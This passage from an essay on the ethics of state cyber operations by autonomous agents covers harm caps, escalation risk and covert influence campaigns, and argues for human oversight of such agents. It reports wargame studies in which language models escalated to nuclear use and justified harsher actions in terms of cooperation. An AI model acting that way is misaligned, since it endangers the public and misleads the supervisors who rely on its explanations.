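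The owners learned of this only afterwards, through their internet providers. The FBI gave no warning because the hackers might have adapted, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The FBI therefore changed thousands of private machines without their owners' consent, and the finding that nothing else was affected comes from the FBI itself. Still, the operation differed strikingly from Stuxnet, because the FBI acted only on machines that already had the malware, knew what its command would do to them, and needed a judge's renewed permission to continue. The method also works on a larger scale. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a similar action against Flax Typhoon's network of more than 200,000 consumer devices.

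### Rare accidents in the botnet case

Now suppose that the botnet agent uses a tool that copies itself and has a 1 per cent chance of spreading to 5,000 servers outside the plan. The expected number of additional servers affected is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, as many as the operation targets. An official who looked only at the most likely outcome, in which the tool doesn't spread, would count none of them.

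The average of 50 servers is useful for comparing plans, but no single operation produces it. The tool spreads to no other servers in 99 operations out of 100, and to 5,000 in the remaining one. An official who has run ten such operations has a 90 per cent chance of having seen no spread, and may well conclude that the tool is safe. Testing offers limited reassurance, because testers would need about 300 runs in a row without a spread to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 per cent. After 100 clean runs, the true risk could still be almost 3 per cent, which would mean an average of 150 servers per operation.

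Large accidents also do more harm per server than small ones. If 50 servers fail, their owners can borrow equipment and send customers elsewhere. If 5,000 fail together, the organisations that would have helped may be down too, or overwhelmed like the hospitals in the cardiac study. If each failure does twice as much harm when thousands happen at once, the 1 per cent risk of losing 5,000 servers is as bad as losing 100 one at a time.

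The least likely outcomes can outweigh all the others. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident as costly as NotPetya adds $1 million to the expected harm, almost three times the value of the theft that the operation would prevent. The calculation therefore depends most on the probability of such an accident, which officials know less about than any other input. Nobody can distinguish a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 risk by testing, because ruling out even the larger risk would take about 30,000 clean runs.

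O'Meara argues that where malware might spread uncontrollably, nobody may be able to quantify the harm to civilians, so compliance with proportionality may be impossible. In that case, he concludes, the law of self-defence prohibits the tool. A rule-writer can apply the same principle by denying the agent any tool that copies itself, rather than arguing about how small the risk is. The agent loses little, because it can deal with 50 known servers one at a time. The rule would be a bigger problem for ECHOTRIBBLE, which may rely on such tools.

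### Choosing the form of the limit

Without self-copying tools, the spread is much less likely, but an agent can still make mistakes on its own, and the clinic is still at risk. The table compares how five limits address the two dangers.

| Limit | Example | Effect on spread | Effect on the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on systems | Change at most 50 servers | Strong, if every change has to pass through the permission layer | None, because its server is one of the 50 |
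| Cap on duration | Restore a shared server after one hour | Shortens outages on servers the agent can still reach | Puts about 25 appointments at risk, not 200 |
| Reversible effects only | Suspend servers, never wipe them | Makes repair cheaper | Saves the records but not the missed appointments |
| Automatic expiry | All permissions end after 48 hours | Stops late actions by the agent | Prevents another outage next month |
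| Geographic limit | Act only in approved countries | Stops deliberate action elsewhere, but not side effects | None, if its server is in an approved country |

The cap on duration protects the clinic most. If its 200 appointments are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, an hour's outage affects 25 of them, and the 10 per cent risk reduces the expected loss to 2.5. Suspending the server at night might disrupt no appointments. But the gang also gets its server back after an hour, so a short suspension is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time, for example to move the bookings to another machine.

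Expiry dates have to come soon to limit harm. Stuxnet's was in June 2012, about two years after its discovery. An expiry date on the agent's permission also doesn't stop software the agent has left behind, so that software needs its own expiry date. Geographic limits have a similar gap, because they control where the agent acts but not where the effects are felt. A server in one country may hold bookings for patients in another, and NotPetya crossed borders through companies' own networks.

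Crude versions of these limits would have blocked the PlugX removal, which changed over 4,000 machines, far more than a cap of 50 would allow, and made permanent deletions. Yet it was much safer than switching off one shared server, because the owners lost nothing they wanted. A cap should therefore count systems whose legitimate functions the agent interrupts, and the rule on reversibility should cover everything except the malware itself. Under these rules, officials could consider cleaning the 40,000 hijacked routers instead of disabling the 50 servers, since cleaning the routers might do less harm even though it would mean changing 800 times as many machines.

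### Objections to counting and capping

Lost appointments, stolen money and damaged trust have no common unit, so it is fair to ask what comparing them means. Hurka concedes that such judgements rest partly on intuition and that many intermediate cases have no clear answer. But he denies that a lack of precise measurement makes comparison impossible. For example, it would plainly be wrong to close a hospital for a week to prevent $100 of fraud, even without an exact way to convert lost care into money.

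Officials can avoid much of the problem by not converting one kind of harm into another. They can set a separate cap for each kind, such as 25 disrupted appointments, no lost records and five hours of other outages, and reject any plan that exceeds one of them. They can also reject any plan that does worse than another on every count. Separate caps fit Hurka's view that some minor harms never add up to a serious one. He thinks that not even a million people may kill someone to save themselves from being tickled, although large numbers can justify somewhat more force. By the same reasoning, preventing a great many trivial thefts might justify an hour's inconvenience but not a serious risk to a patient's life. A plan can still come close to every cap at once, so somebody has to consider its harms together.

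Agents and officials can also treat a cap as an allowance. An agent permitted to interrupt five servers an hour may interrupt five because the rule allows it, and officials may plan operations to fit the cap. The Lieber Institute post warns of a similar problem in the law of armed conflict, where states may design operations to stay just below the threshold for stricter rules. A cap is still needed, because without one the same officials would have no limit, but it should come from the approved plan. An operation against 12 servers would get a cap of 12, and the agent would need evidence for each server whether or not it had reached the cap. Reviewers can also check whether operations bunch just below a limit. If the limit is an hour and most outages last 58 minutes, somebody is treating the limit as a target.

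Small operations that each pass the test can still do great harm together. If a state ran the botnet operation every week for a year, with the same risks each time, clinics would lose an expected 1,040 appointments. If it also used the self-copying tool each week, there would be a 41 per cent chance that the tool would spread to 5,000 servers at least once. Some governments argue that a series of small cyberattacks against them can add up to an armed attack, although O'Meara notes that the law on this is unsettled. A state that makes this argument should also add up the harm from its own small attacks.

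Philosophers disagree about how harm already done should count in deciding whether to continue. Suppose officials decide that stopping the gang is worth losing at most 200 appointments. The agent acts, the backup fails, the clinic loses all 200, and the gang moves to new servers. On what McMahan calls the Quota View, the state must stop because it has used up its allowance. On the Prospective View, which he defends, only future harm matters, so the state may try again if the next attempt is worth its own risks. McMahan was drawn to the Quota View but gave it up, partly because it would forbid a state that had used up its allowance from finishing a just war, even if finishing it would kill only one more bystander.

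*Moral Sunk Costs* objects that the Prospective View sets no limit on the total harm. In its example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. Each pull has a chance of stopping the trolley safely and a chance of killing one person and sending the trolley round again. On that view, if the first pull was justified, so is every later one, however many people have died. The paper proposes a middle position, the Discount View, on which the reasons for pursuing a goal weaken as the harm done in pursuing it grows, but never disappear. A small risk can then remain acceptable after many failures, but a large one eventually becomes unacceptable.

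That compromise requires judgement at every step, so the people who supervise the agent should apply it, not the agent itself. The agent can follow a simple quota and stop when actual losses reach 200 appointments. An official can then grant a new quota only after explaining why the last forecast was wrong and why the next attempt is likely to do better, with a stronger case needed each time. All agencies that run such agents should share one quota, since ten agencies with separate quotas of 200 could cause the same clinic to lose 2,000 appointments.

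## Judging the risk of escalation

The worst thing an operation could do is start a war, and war is also the harm whose probability officials can estimate least well. Frowe would leave this risk to proportionality, while *jus ad vim* makes a low probability of escalation a separate test. Both approaches need some idea of how likely war is. The history of cyber operations between states is fairly reassuring, but people ran almost all of those operations, at a pace people could manage.

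### Three meanings of escalation

"Escalation" can mean that a conflict becomes more intense, spreads to more countries or more kinds of target, or becomes a war. The table applies a cap of 1 per cent to each meaning in the botnet case, using invented probabilities.

| Meaning | Example | Probability | Result under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intense | The gang attacks a hospital network in revenge | 20% | Fails |
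| Wider | A host country punishes the acting state's companies, and its ally joins in | 3% | Fails |
| War | A host country responds with armed force and fighting follows | 0.1% | Passes |

Whether an operation risks escalation depends entirely on how escalation is defined, so a rule has to include a definition. Brunstetter and Braun use the word to mean war. The definition also affects how to read the historical record. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers a proposition from earlier scholars that cyber conflict has grown more intense and spread within cyberspace, but has not yet escalated out of it. So people who cite the record as evidence that cyber operations don't escalate usually mean that they don't lead to war.

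A rule-writer should apply the cap only to war, because a cap on every kind of retaliation would forbid almost any action against a dangerous gang. Revenge attacks and disputes with host governments still count as harms under proportionality. They are also useful warnings, because officials can observe them and they often come before anything worse.

### What officials would have to estimate

A government that finds the agent on a server in its territory has to work out who sent it and why, possibly without knowing about the gang. If the hosting company also serves the country's defence ministry, the government may conclude that a foreign state is preparing an attack.

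Hiding a state's role in an attack has mixed effects. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are more likely to draw retaliation, but that the retaliation is milder. In an experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found less support for retaliation when people were less certain who the attacker was, although this also depended on whom they suspected. The two claims are compatible, because a government can be sure who attacked it even if the attacker denies it.

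Officials also have to estimate what the target could do in return. It might use sanctions, arrests, armed force, its own hackers or a friendly criminal group. Intelligence agencies already track many of these capabilities, so this is probably the easiest estimate to make.

The target's tolerance is much harder to judge, because governments seldom publish their limits and may not know them before an incident. Tolerance also changes with events. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that cyber capabilities act as a "pressure-release valve" in relatively peaceful times by giving leaders nonlethal options. They add that the risk depends on relations between the states and can change quickly. A host country that would ignore an operation in March might see the same operation as the start of an invasion during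 a border crisis in June.

The 0.1 per cent in the table could come from multiplying three guesses. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a host government reads the operation as a hostile act by a state, a 10 per cent chance that it then retaliates, and a 5 per cent chance that the retaliation leads to war. The combined risk is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1 per cent. If each guess is three times too low, the true risk is 2.7 per cent, and if each is three times too high, it is about 0.004 per cent. Errors of that size would not be surprising, so an official acting in good faith could arrive at a figure above or below almost any cap.

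### The evidence for restraint

Most of the research suggests that people are more reluctant to use force in response to a cyberattack than to a physical attack. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described one experiment in Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, read about an attack on critical infrastructure, and the researchers varied the method and the damage. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional, and 62 per cent if it was nuclear.

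The reasons for this gap are unclear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none had happened. If so, the reluctance might disappear after a real one. Support for bombing another country was still high, at 42 per cent.

Milder scenarios produce more restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on crisis games and a survey of 800 people. About 52 per cent of survey respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted escalatory offensive action.

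Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, concluded that cyber operations offer a way out of escalation. Their study surveyed participants from the United States, Russia and Israel, according to C4ISRNET's *Why more research is needed to craft good cyber policy* (2020). The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objected that this conclusion was an extrapolation, because the studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis.

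Later wargames answer part of that objection. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) put players in a military dispute between equally powerful rivals and randomly varied whether the dispute involved a cyberattack and whether players could respond with one. Players with cyber options escalated less than those without, whether or not the dispute involved a cyberattack, apparently because they used cyber responses in place of conventional force. This is good evidence about a state already choosing how to retaliate, but weaker support for starting an operation against a botnet, where the alternative is calling the local police rather than using conventional force.

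Historical research supports the same conclusion. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) examine cyber operations between rival states and argue for restraint. Valeriano and other researchers have also catalogued hundreds of such incidents and found little sign that they lead to war. In *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) reject the common belief that cyberspace is prone to escalation. They test their theory on America's dealings with its main rivals, the role of cyber operations in international crises, and possible future conflicts. Erica Lonergan has nevertheless told the Atlantic Council that the question is still debated.

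War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* groups the explanations for restraint into how states behave strategically, how they run their operations, and what cyber tools can do. Rivals fear retaliation and have tacitly accepted some upper limits. Many cyber tools also have limited effects, so the target has less reason to retaliate.

The historical record has two weaknesses as a guide to the risk of escalation. It includes only the incidents that somebody made public. States also presumably avoided the operations they thought most likely to start a war, so the record mostly covers operations that cautious people had judged safe enough.

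### The exception for nuclear command

Restraint was much weaker in a wargame about the systems that control nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results from 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial crisis with an equally strong rival. The researchers gave some teams a cyber tool that would probably cut the rival off from its nuclear weapons for a time, told others that the rival had such a tool, did both for a third group, and did neither for a fourth.

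No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of two scenarios. In the more severe one, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Among the teams that had the tool in that scenario, 82 per cent of those that were not vulnerable to one themselves used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were. About 30 per cent of the teams without the tool included one in their plans anyway. Of the teams that had the tool, 21 per cent of those that were not vulnerable used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those that were. No other teams used them.

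The danger came mainly from overconfidence. Teams with the tool often combined it with air strikes or other attacks on the rival's arsenal, while teams that feared for their own command systems usually became more careful about using nuclear weapons. Many players thought the cyberattack was one of the less escalatory options because it was covert. The researchers had deliberately made the tool more effective than a real one would probably be, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the temptation to use such a tool could easily arise in a real crisis.

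### Whether restraint carries over to agents

Some of the reasons for restraint would still apply if agents ran the operations. A temporary shutdown does little damage whether a person or an agent carries it out, and a host government could still respond in ways that fall far short of war. An agent may even be steadier than a frightened official, and a permission layer can hold it to limits that an angry commander might ignore.

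Other reasons depend on people. States have had a limited number of skilled hackers, which has limited how many operations they could run. An agent removes much of that constraint, so a government could run as many operations in a month as it once ran in years. It might judge each operation by the old record and not notice that the target now faces far more of them.

Speed leaves less time to use the alternatives. If two rival agents respond to each other, with a new move every ten seconds, they make 360 moves in an hour. By then, the host country's foreign minister might still be waiting for a first briefing. Neither government would have chosen most of those moves, but each would see the other's as deliberate.

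Signals also become harder to read when agents carry out the operations. Between human teams, a pause can show that a government wants to calm things down, and a strike on an unusual target can be a warning. With an agent, the pause may be a software fault, and the choice of target may be a mistake. The other government doesn't know whether either was deliberate, and may have its own agent interpreting the evidence.

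Some governments may remove people from the decision to retaliate. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states have reasons to field military cyber agents before testing them fully. One reason is to build a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate without human input if an attack cut the state off or killed its leaders. Some teams in the nuclear wargame responded similarly to a threat to their command systems. They gave junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the launch.

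### Language models in simulated crises

There is no public record of two states' autonomous agents fighting each other, so researchers have used games to study how language models behave in a crisis. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, all long out of date, make decisions for invented nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

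In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

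At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight forms of concession on the menu. When a model took a nuclear-level action (a threat or a strike), its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so time pressure alone may not explain the difference.

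The games also included random accidents, in which the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only that model was informed of the accident, so to its opponent the action looked like a deliberate attack. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, but not the maximum one.

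The models' behaviour depended heavily on their opponent. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. So a government that tested its agent only against copies of that agent could conclude it was safe, then see it behave quite differently against a rival's agent.

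Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

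The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

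*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with groups of students who chose from the same menus of actions in four simulated crises. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, they matched 16 to 33 per cent of the time, about what random choice would produce from menus of three to six options. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models still explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. A supervisor who read only an agent's explanations could miss that its actions were getting harsher.

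Payne's 95 per cent is not fairly comparable with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the wargame's more serious scenario. Payne's games could last 40 turns and had winners and losers, while the human teams wrote a single plan for each scenario. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options do not include asking for more information or consulting an ally. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also states that it does not assume models directly mirror human leaders or states.

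These games can reveal ways for an agent to fail, such as escalating near a deadline, mistaking an accident for an attack, or changing its answer when someone repeats the question. We can't use them to estimate the probability that a botnet operation leads to war. A bad result is a good reason to withhold authority from an agent, but a good result is a much weaker reason to grant it, because the next opponent or scenario may be different.

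### Small risks and many operations

Suppose officials knew that each operation had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war. A human team that ran ten a year would face a yearly risk of about 1 per cent. If a fleet of agents ran 1,000 a year with the same risk per operation, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

To keep the total under 5 per cent, each operation's risk would have to be about 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. A cap of 1 per cent per operation might be reasonable for a single strike, but it would be too high for a fleet, because after 69 operations just under that cap the chance of war would be about 50 per cent.

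As with the self-copying tool, nobody can confirm a risk this small by counting clean runs, because that would take about 60,000 operations without a war. Simulated tests can't make up the number, because they can't reproduce how a real government would respond. A historical record of 300 operations without a war is compatible with a risk as high as 1 per cent per operation, which would make war almost certain over 1,000 operations. The true risk is probably much lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from judgement about how states behave rather than from the record.

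The calculation also assumes that the operations are independent, and they rarely would be. Suppose each operation carries no risk of war in calm years and a 1 per cent risk in crisis years, and that one year in ten brings a crisis. The average risk per operation is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of war in a year with 1,000 operations falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Officials could avoid most of that remaining danger by stopping operations when a crisis began, even if they didn't know these numbers precisely.

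Operations can also wear down a target's patience, making later ones more dangerous than earlier ones even when they look the same. Suppose the risk of escalation rises steadily from almost nothing for the first operation to 0.2 per cent for the thousandth. The total risk across all 1,000 is again about 63 per cent. Stopping after 500 would reduce it to about 22 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if every operation carried the same 0.1 per cent risk.

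A shared flaw can also link operations. If every agent uses the same software to recognise military systems, one error could send all of them into the same kind of forbidden network on the same day, which the target would see as a coordinated attack.

### Limits that need no precise forecast

Officials can't measure the risk well enough to rely on a numerical cap alone, so they also need limits that reduce the risk without requiring them to measure it. The clearest is a ban on agents entering the most dangerous targets, which are systems that command nuclear weapons or warn of a nuclear attack. Officials should set this ban before any crisis, because the wargame teams found such targets more attractive as the danger grew.

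Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note. Those statements concern the decision to launch, so they would not stop an agent from breaking into the network that carries the order. Schneider and colleagues warn that states would find it hard to agree on a norm against such attacks and could not really verify compliance. A state can still adopt the ban alone, since it also protects that state from the consequences of its own agent's mistakes.

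These systems are hard to recognise because governments keep them secret, and some communications networks may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A list of forbidden addresses would therefore have gaps. It is safer to ban the agent from every military network of a nuclear-armed state and from any network whose owner it cannot identify. This would barely restrict the botnet agent, which needs access only to rented commercial servers, but it would greatly restrict an agent built to fight another military. For that reason, officials should not let an agent of that kind choose its own targets.

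Every act of retaliation should require a human decision, even where an agent may block incoming attacks without approval. This rules out a cyber "dead hand" that retaliates automatically, and it stops two agents from trading attacks while their governments are still finding out what happened.

Limits on the number of operations have to apply to the whole fleet, so agencies that share a quota for harm should also share a cap on operations in each target country. A sensible starting cap is the pace of past human operations, because the evidence of restraint comes from operations at roughly that pace. Officials could then raise the cap slowly and watch how other governments react. Those reactions are still weak evidence, because a government may say nothing until it loses patience.

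Agents should also pause when the target responds. The rule needs a list of observable events, such as an official protest, a retaliatory intrusion, the recall of an ambassador or a military alert. Any of these would suspend every agent operating in that country for perhaps 72 hours, and an official would have to sign off before work resumed. A wider crisis between the two states should have the same effect, even if it is unrelated to the botnet. A rival could exploit the rule by protesting whenever it wanted the agents to stop, but that risk is usually worth accepting for an operation against fraud.

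Permission to act should expire, but Payne's results suggest that the agent's instructions should not describe expiry as failure or offer a reward for finishing before the deadline. Either could push the agent into harsher action in the final hour, even though the limit is meant to restrain it. If 12 of the 50 servers are still running after 48 hours, the agent should stop and report that.

Governments can address misreading, which no software limit prevents, by communicating with each other. The acting state could tell the three host countries about the operation beforehand, or at least set up a contact who can answer within minutes if something goes wrong. In Payne's games, the side that had an accident could not prove that it was an accident. A real government can do better by promptly admitting the mistake, identifying the affected systems and explaining how to remove the software.

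Admitting an accident reveals an operation that the state may have wanted to deny, and the target may not believe the explanation. The state will be more credible if it stops its other agents in the target country before it calls to explain. A person should make the call, because an apology from the agent that caused the damage would be hard to distinguish from part of the attack.

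## When influencing a foreign public is wrong

An influence operation can succeed without breaking a machine or injuring anyone, so tests designed for force are hard to apply to it. Proportionality requires weighing harm, but a false belief may do no damage for years, or ever. Discrimination prohibits targeting civilians, but most influence operations target only civilians. Rule-writers therefore have to decide what, if anything, is wrong with changing a foreign public's mind.

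### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to reject a port deal with a rival. It could try four methods:

- Persuasion gives people reasons that they can assess for themselves. The government publishes the loan terms under its own name and argues that the port will never pay for itself.
- Deception gives people a false belief. The government circulates a forged contract, or sets up a fake local newspaper so that readers don't know a foreign state is behind it.
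- Manipulation gets around people's judgement, often by exploiting fear or prejudice. The government finds families who have lost someone in an accident at work and sends them photographs of dock accidents every night, all of them genuine.
- Coercion attaches a threat to a choice. The government warns that it will stop grain exports if the deal goes ahead.

One campaign can combine several of these. The fake newspaper might print only true stories and still deceive its readers about who is speaking. That matters because people normally allow for a foreign state's interests when they know one is speaking. Czepulonis (2025) finds in *Disinformation Online and the Principle of Non-Intervention* that disinformation typically misleads in both ways, with false or distorted content and a hidden foreign author.

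### Whether covert influence can be justified

The principal ethical objection to influence is that it threatens people's autonomy, according to RAND's *Planning Ethical Influence Operations* (2023), a framework for American military planners. Someone fooled by the forged contract carries out a foreign government's plan while thinking the decision is their own. If enough voters are fooled, the country loses some of its ability to govern itself. On this view, the forgery wrongs the voters even if the port was a bad deal. Skerker similarly argues that it is presumptively immoral for liberal states to deceive or manipulate "non-liable audiences", meaning people who have done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets.

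Unlike a count of harms, this view explains what is wrong with a lie that does no measurable damage. It is less clear why a foreign lie should be worse than a domestic politician's. People abroad also have a stake in many elections, and *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities* makes a case for accepting foreign influence and even interference in democratic processes. But having a stake is a reason to be heard, which open persuasion already allows, not a reason to impersonate a voter.

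Other philosophers think deception can be a form of defence. The best-known argument is Fabre's *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018). In its example, President Jones has ordered a large invasion of a neighbouring country and is running for re-election against Smith, who would stop it. Fabre holds that citizens have no right to use their votes to authorize mass violations of human rights, and that voters who do so forfeit their democratic rights, much as an attacker forfeits the right not to be harmed in self-defence. The neighbour may therefore run propaganda against Jones, finance Smith's campaign or, more controversially, tamper with the vote.

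One objection is that Jones may have lied to the voters about the war. Fabre replies that voters who would reject Jones if they knew the truth should welcome the interference, and that voters who would support Jones anyway have forfeited their rights. But voters whom Jones has deceived have good reason to welcome the truth, and no good reason to welcome being deceived again from abroad.

Fabre also limits the conclusion, because disinformation and vote-tampering might destroy enough trust to undermine democracy itself, which could be worse than targeted sanctions or even a very quick war. Fabre's cases also involve large-scale human rights violations, so the argument gives little support to a government that merely dislikes a port deal.

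Bjola, in *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda*, adapts just cause, legitimate authority and proportionality to a state that is already the victim of propaganda. The state has to document the harm truthfully and be careful about whom it blames. Whoever responds must be accountable, consistent and effective. The response then depends on how often the propaganda comes and how much harm it does:

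- If it is rare and the harm is diffuse, the state should only defend itself, such as by exposing false stories and teaching people to recognise them.
- If it is frequent and plausibly serious, the state may act against the people directly responsible.
- If it is very frequent and great harm is reasonably certain, the state may also act against the decision-makers, even at some risk to the general public.

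Requiring both frequency and harm is sensible, because an agent can produce a million posts that nobody reads. But Bjola concedes that the harm may become clear only in hindsight, so a government could reach the most permissive level based on its own fears.

A third group of arguments compares influence operations with their alternatives. Fabre finds it puzzling that electoral subversion seems to attract more condemnation than war, which is far more destructive. If a false radio message persuades a garrison to surrender, no assault is needed. The comparison is convincing where the state would otherwise be justified in using violence. In peacetime, though, the alternative to a covert lie is usually an open argument, which is milder than the lie.

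### When propaganda becomes unlawful intervention

The rule against intervention is one of the legal thresholds for cyber operations. It protects a state's freedom to decide matters such as its political system or its response to an epidemic, not the judgement of individual citizens. An operation breaches the rule only if it is coercive. In 1986 the International Court of Justice called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it.

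Czepulonis describes two models of coercion that lawyers use. Under the extortion model, a state makes a demand and threatens to punish another state for refusing. Covert propaganda rarely fits this model because it contains no demand, and announcing one would put the audience on guard. Under the control model, a state coerces another by taking away its control over its own affairs, whether or not the victim notices. Changing the vote count in an election is a clear example. Czepulonis thinks this model suits disinformation better, and that lies about vaccines could count as coercion if they thwarted a government's efforts to protect its people.

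Governments disagree about which influence operations break the rule. New Zealand thinks a prolonged and coordinated disinformation operation may do so if it significantly undermines a state's public health efforts in a pandemic. The German government says that disinformation may be "akin to coercion" if it incites riots or civil strife and so disrupts an election. Iran's position is much broader and covers mass messages to voters meant to affect the result. Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden have listed activities that do not break the rule, including criticism, persuasion and propaganda, but none of the five listed disinformation.

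Scholars disagree too. Wheatley's *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy* treats propaganda as coercive if it aims to undermine a state's political decision-making so that the state has no choice but to act as the outside power wishes. Others would drop the coercion requirement for cyberspace because they think almost nothing there would meet it.

Much of the difficulty is in measuring influence, because people can ignore a post and it is hard to tell which of their opinions came from it. The African Union maintains that attempted coercion is unlawful even if it fails, according to CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*. But someone would still have to show that a failed campaign could have had grave effects. Czepulonis suggests that such obstacles may explain why states have rarely called a particular disinformation campaign a breach of international law. A rule that prohibited only unlawful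 intervention would therefore permit most covert lies.

### The American campaign against Sinovac

When New Zealand published its view in December 2020, the US military was secretly running a campaign in the Philippines that came close to New Zealand's description. Reuters revealed the campaign in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024).

The campaign began in the spring of 2020. Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, used fake accounts to pose as Filipinos and disparage the masks, test kits and vaccine that China was supplying. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, then called Twitter, with tens of thousands of followers in total. One post said the virus was real but Chinese masks and vaccines were fake. In Central Asia and the Middle East, a parallel campaign spread the claim among Muslims that the Chinese vaccine contained pork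 gelatin, which its maker, Sinovac, denied.

Facebook warned the Pentagon about the accounts in the summer of 2020, and the Pentagon promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID but did not. In the spring of 2021, the White House ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages, but some deceptive messages about COVID continued into that summer.

The Pentagon later told the Philippine government that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and efficacy and had made "some missteps", according to a document described in Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). But a spokesman said an initial review found the military was not responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters had cited. He would not say whether contractors were.

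The Pentagon had a grievance that could support a just cause. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American service member brought the virus to Wuhan, and US prosecutors say Chinese intelligence operatives spread a related story through fake accounts. This grievance would justify exposing the accounts and rebutting the story. But offering another country a vaccine is not a wrong, even if the offer wins influence. An officer involved told Reuters the aim was to "drag China through the mud". Fabre's argument doesn't justify the posts either, because the Filipinos who read them had forfeited nothing.

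The campaign fails the test of last resort. The United States could have answered the Chinese story in its own name, published what it knew about the vaccine, or sent vaccines of its own. Another officer said America had not done a good job of sharing vaccines, so "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". That does not make deception a last resort, because the government itself had turned down the better alternatives.

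At least six senior American diplomats objected at the time. Under earlier rules, the Pentagon needed embassy approval for such operations in peacetime, so their objections might have ended the plan. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the diplomats even though the country was not at war with either.

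Proportionality is harder to judge because nobody knows how many people the posts reached or persuaded. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the 114 million people in the Philippines were fully vaccinated, and almost 24,000 had died of COVID-19. The campaign may have contributed to the low vaccination rate, but so may Filipinos' existing distrust of China and a scare over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier, which had made many of them wary of vaccines in general. Sinovac's vaccine arrived only in March 2021, so most of the posts probably appeared before any Filipino could have refused it.

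Even a small effect could have been serious, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the posts led 10,000 people to put off vaccination and that one in 1,000 of them died as a result. The campaign would have killed ten people. Doubts about one vaccine can also spread to others. In Pakistan, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme to search for Osama bin Laden, and the programme's exposure led to a backlash against polio vaccination, including attacks on health workers.

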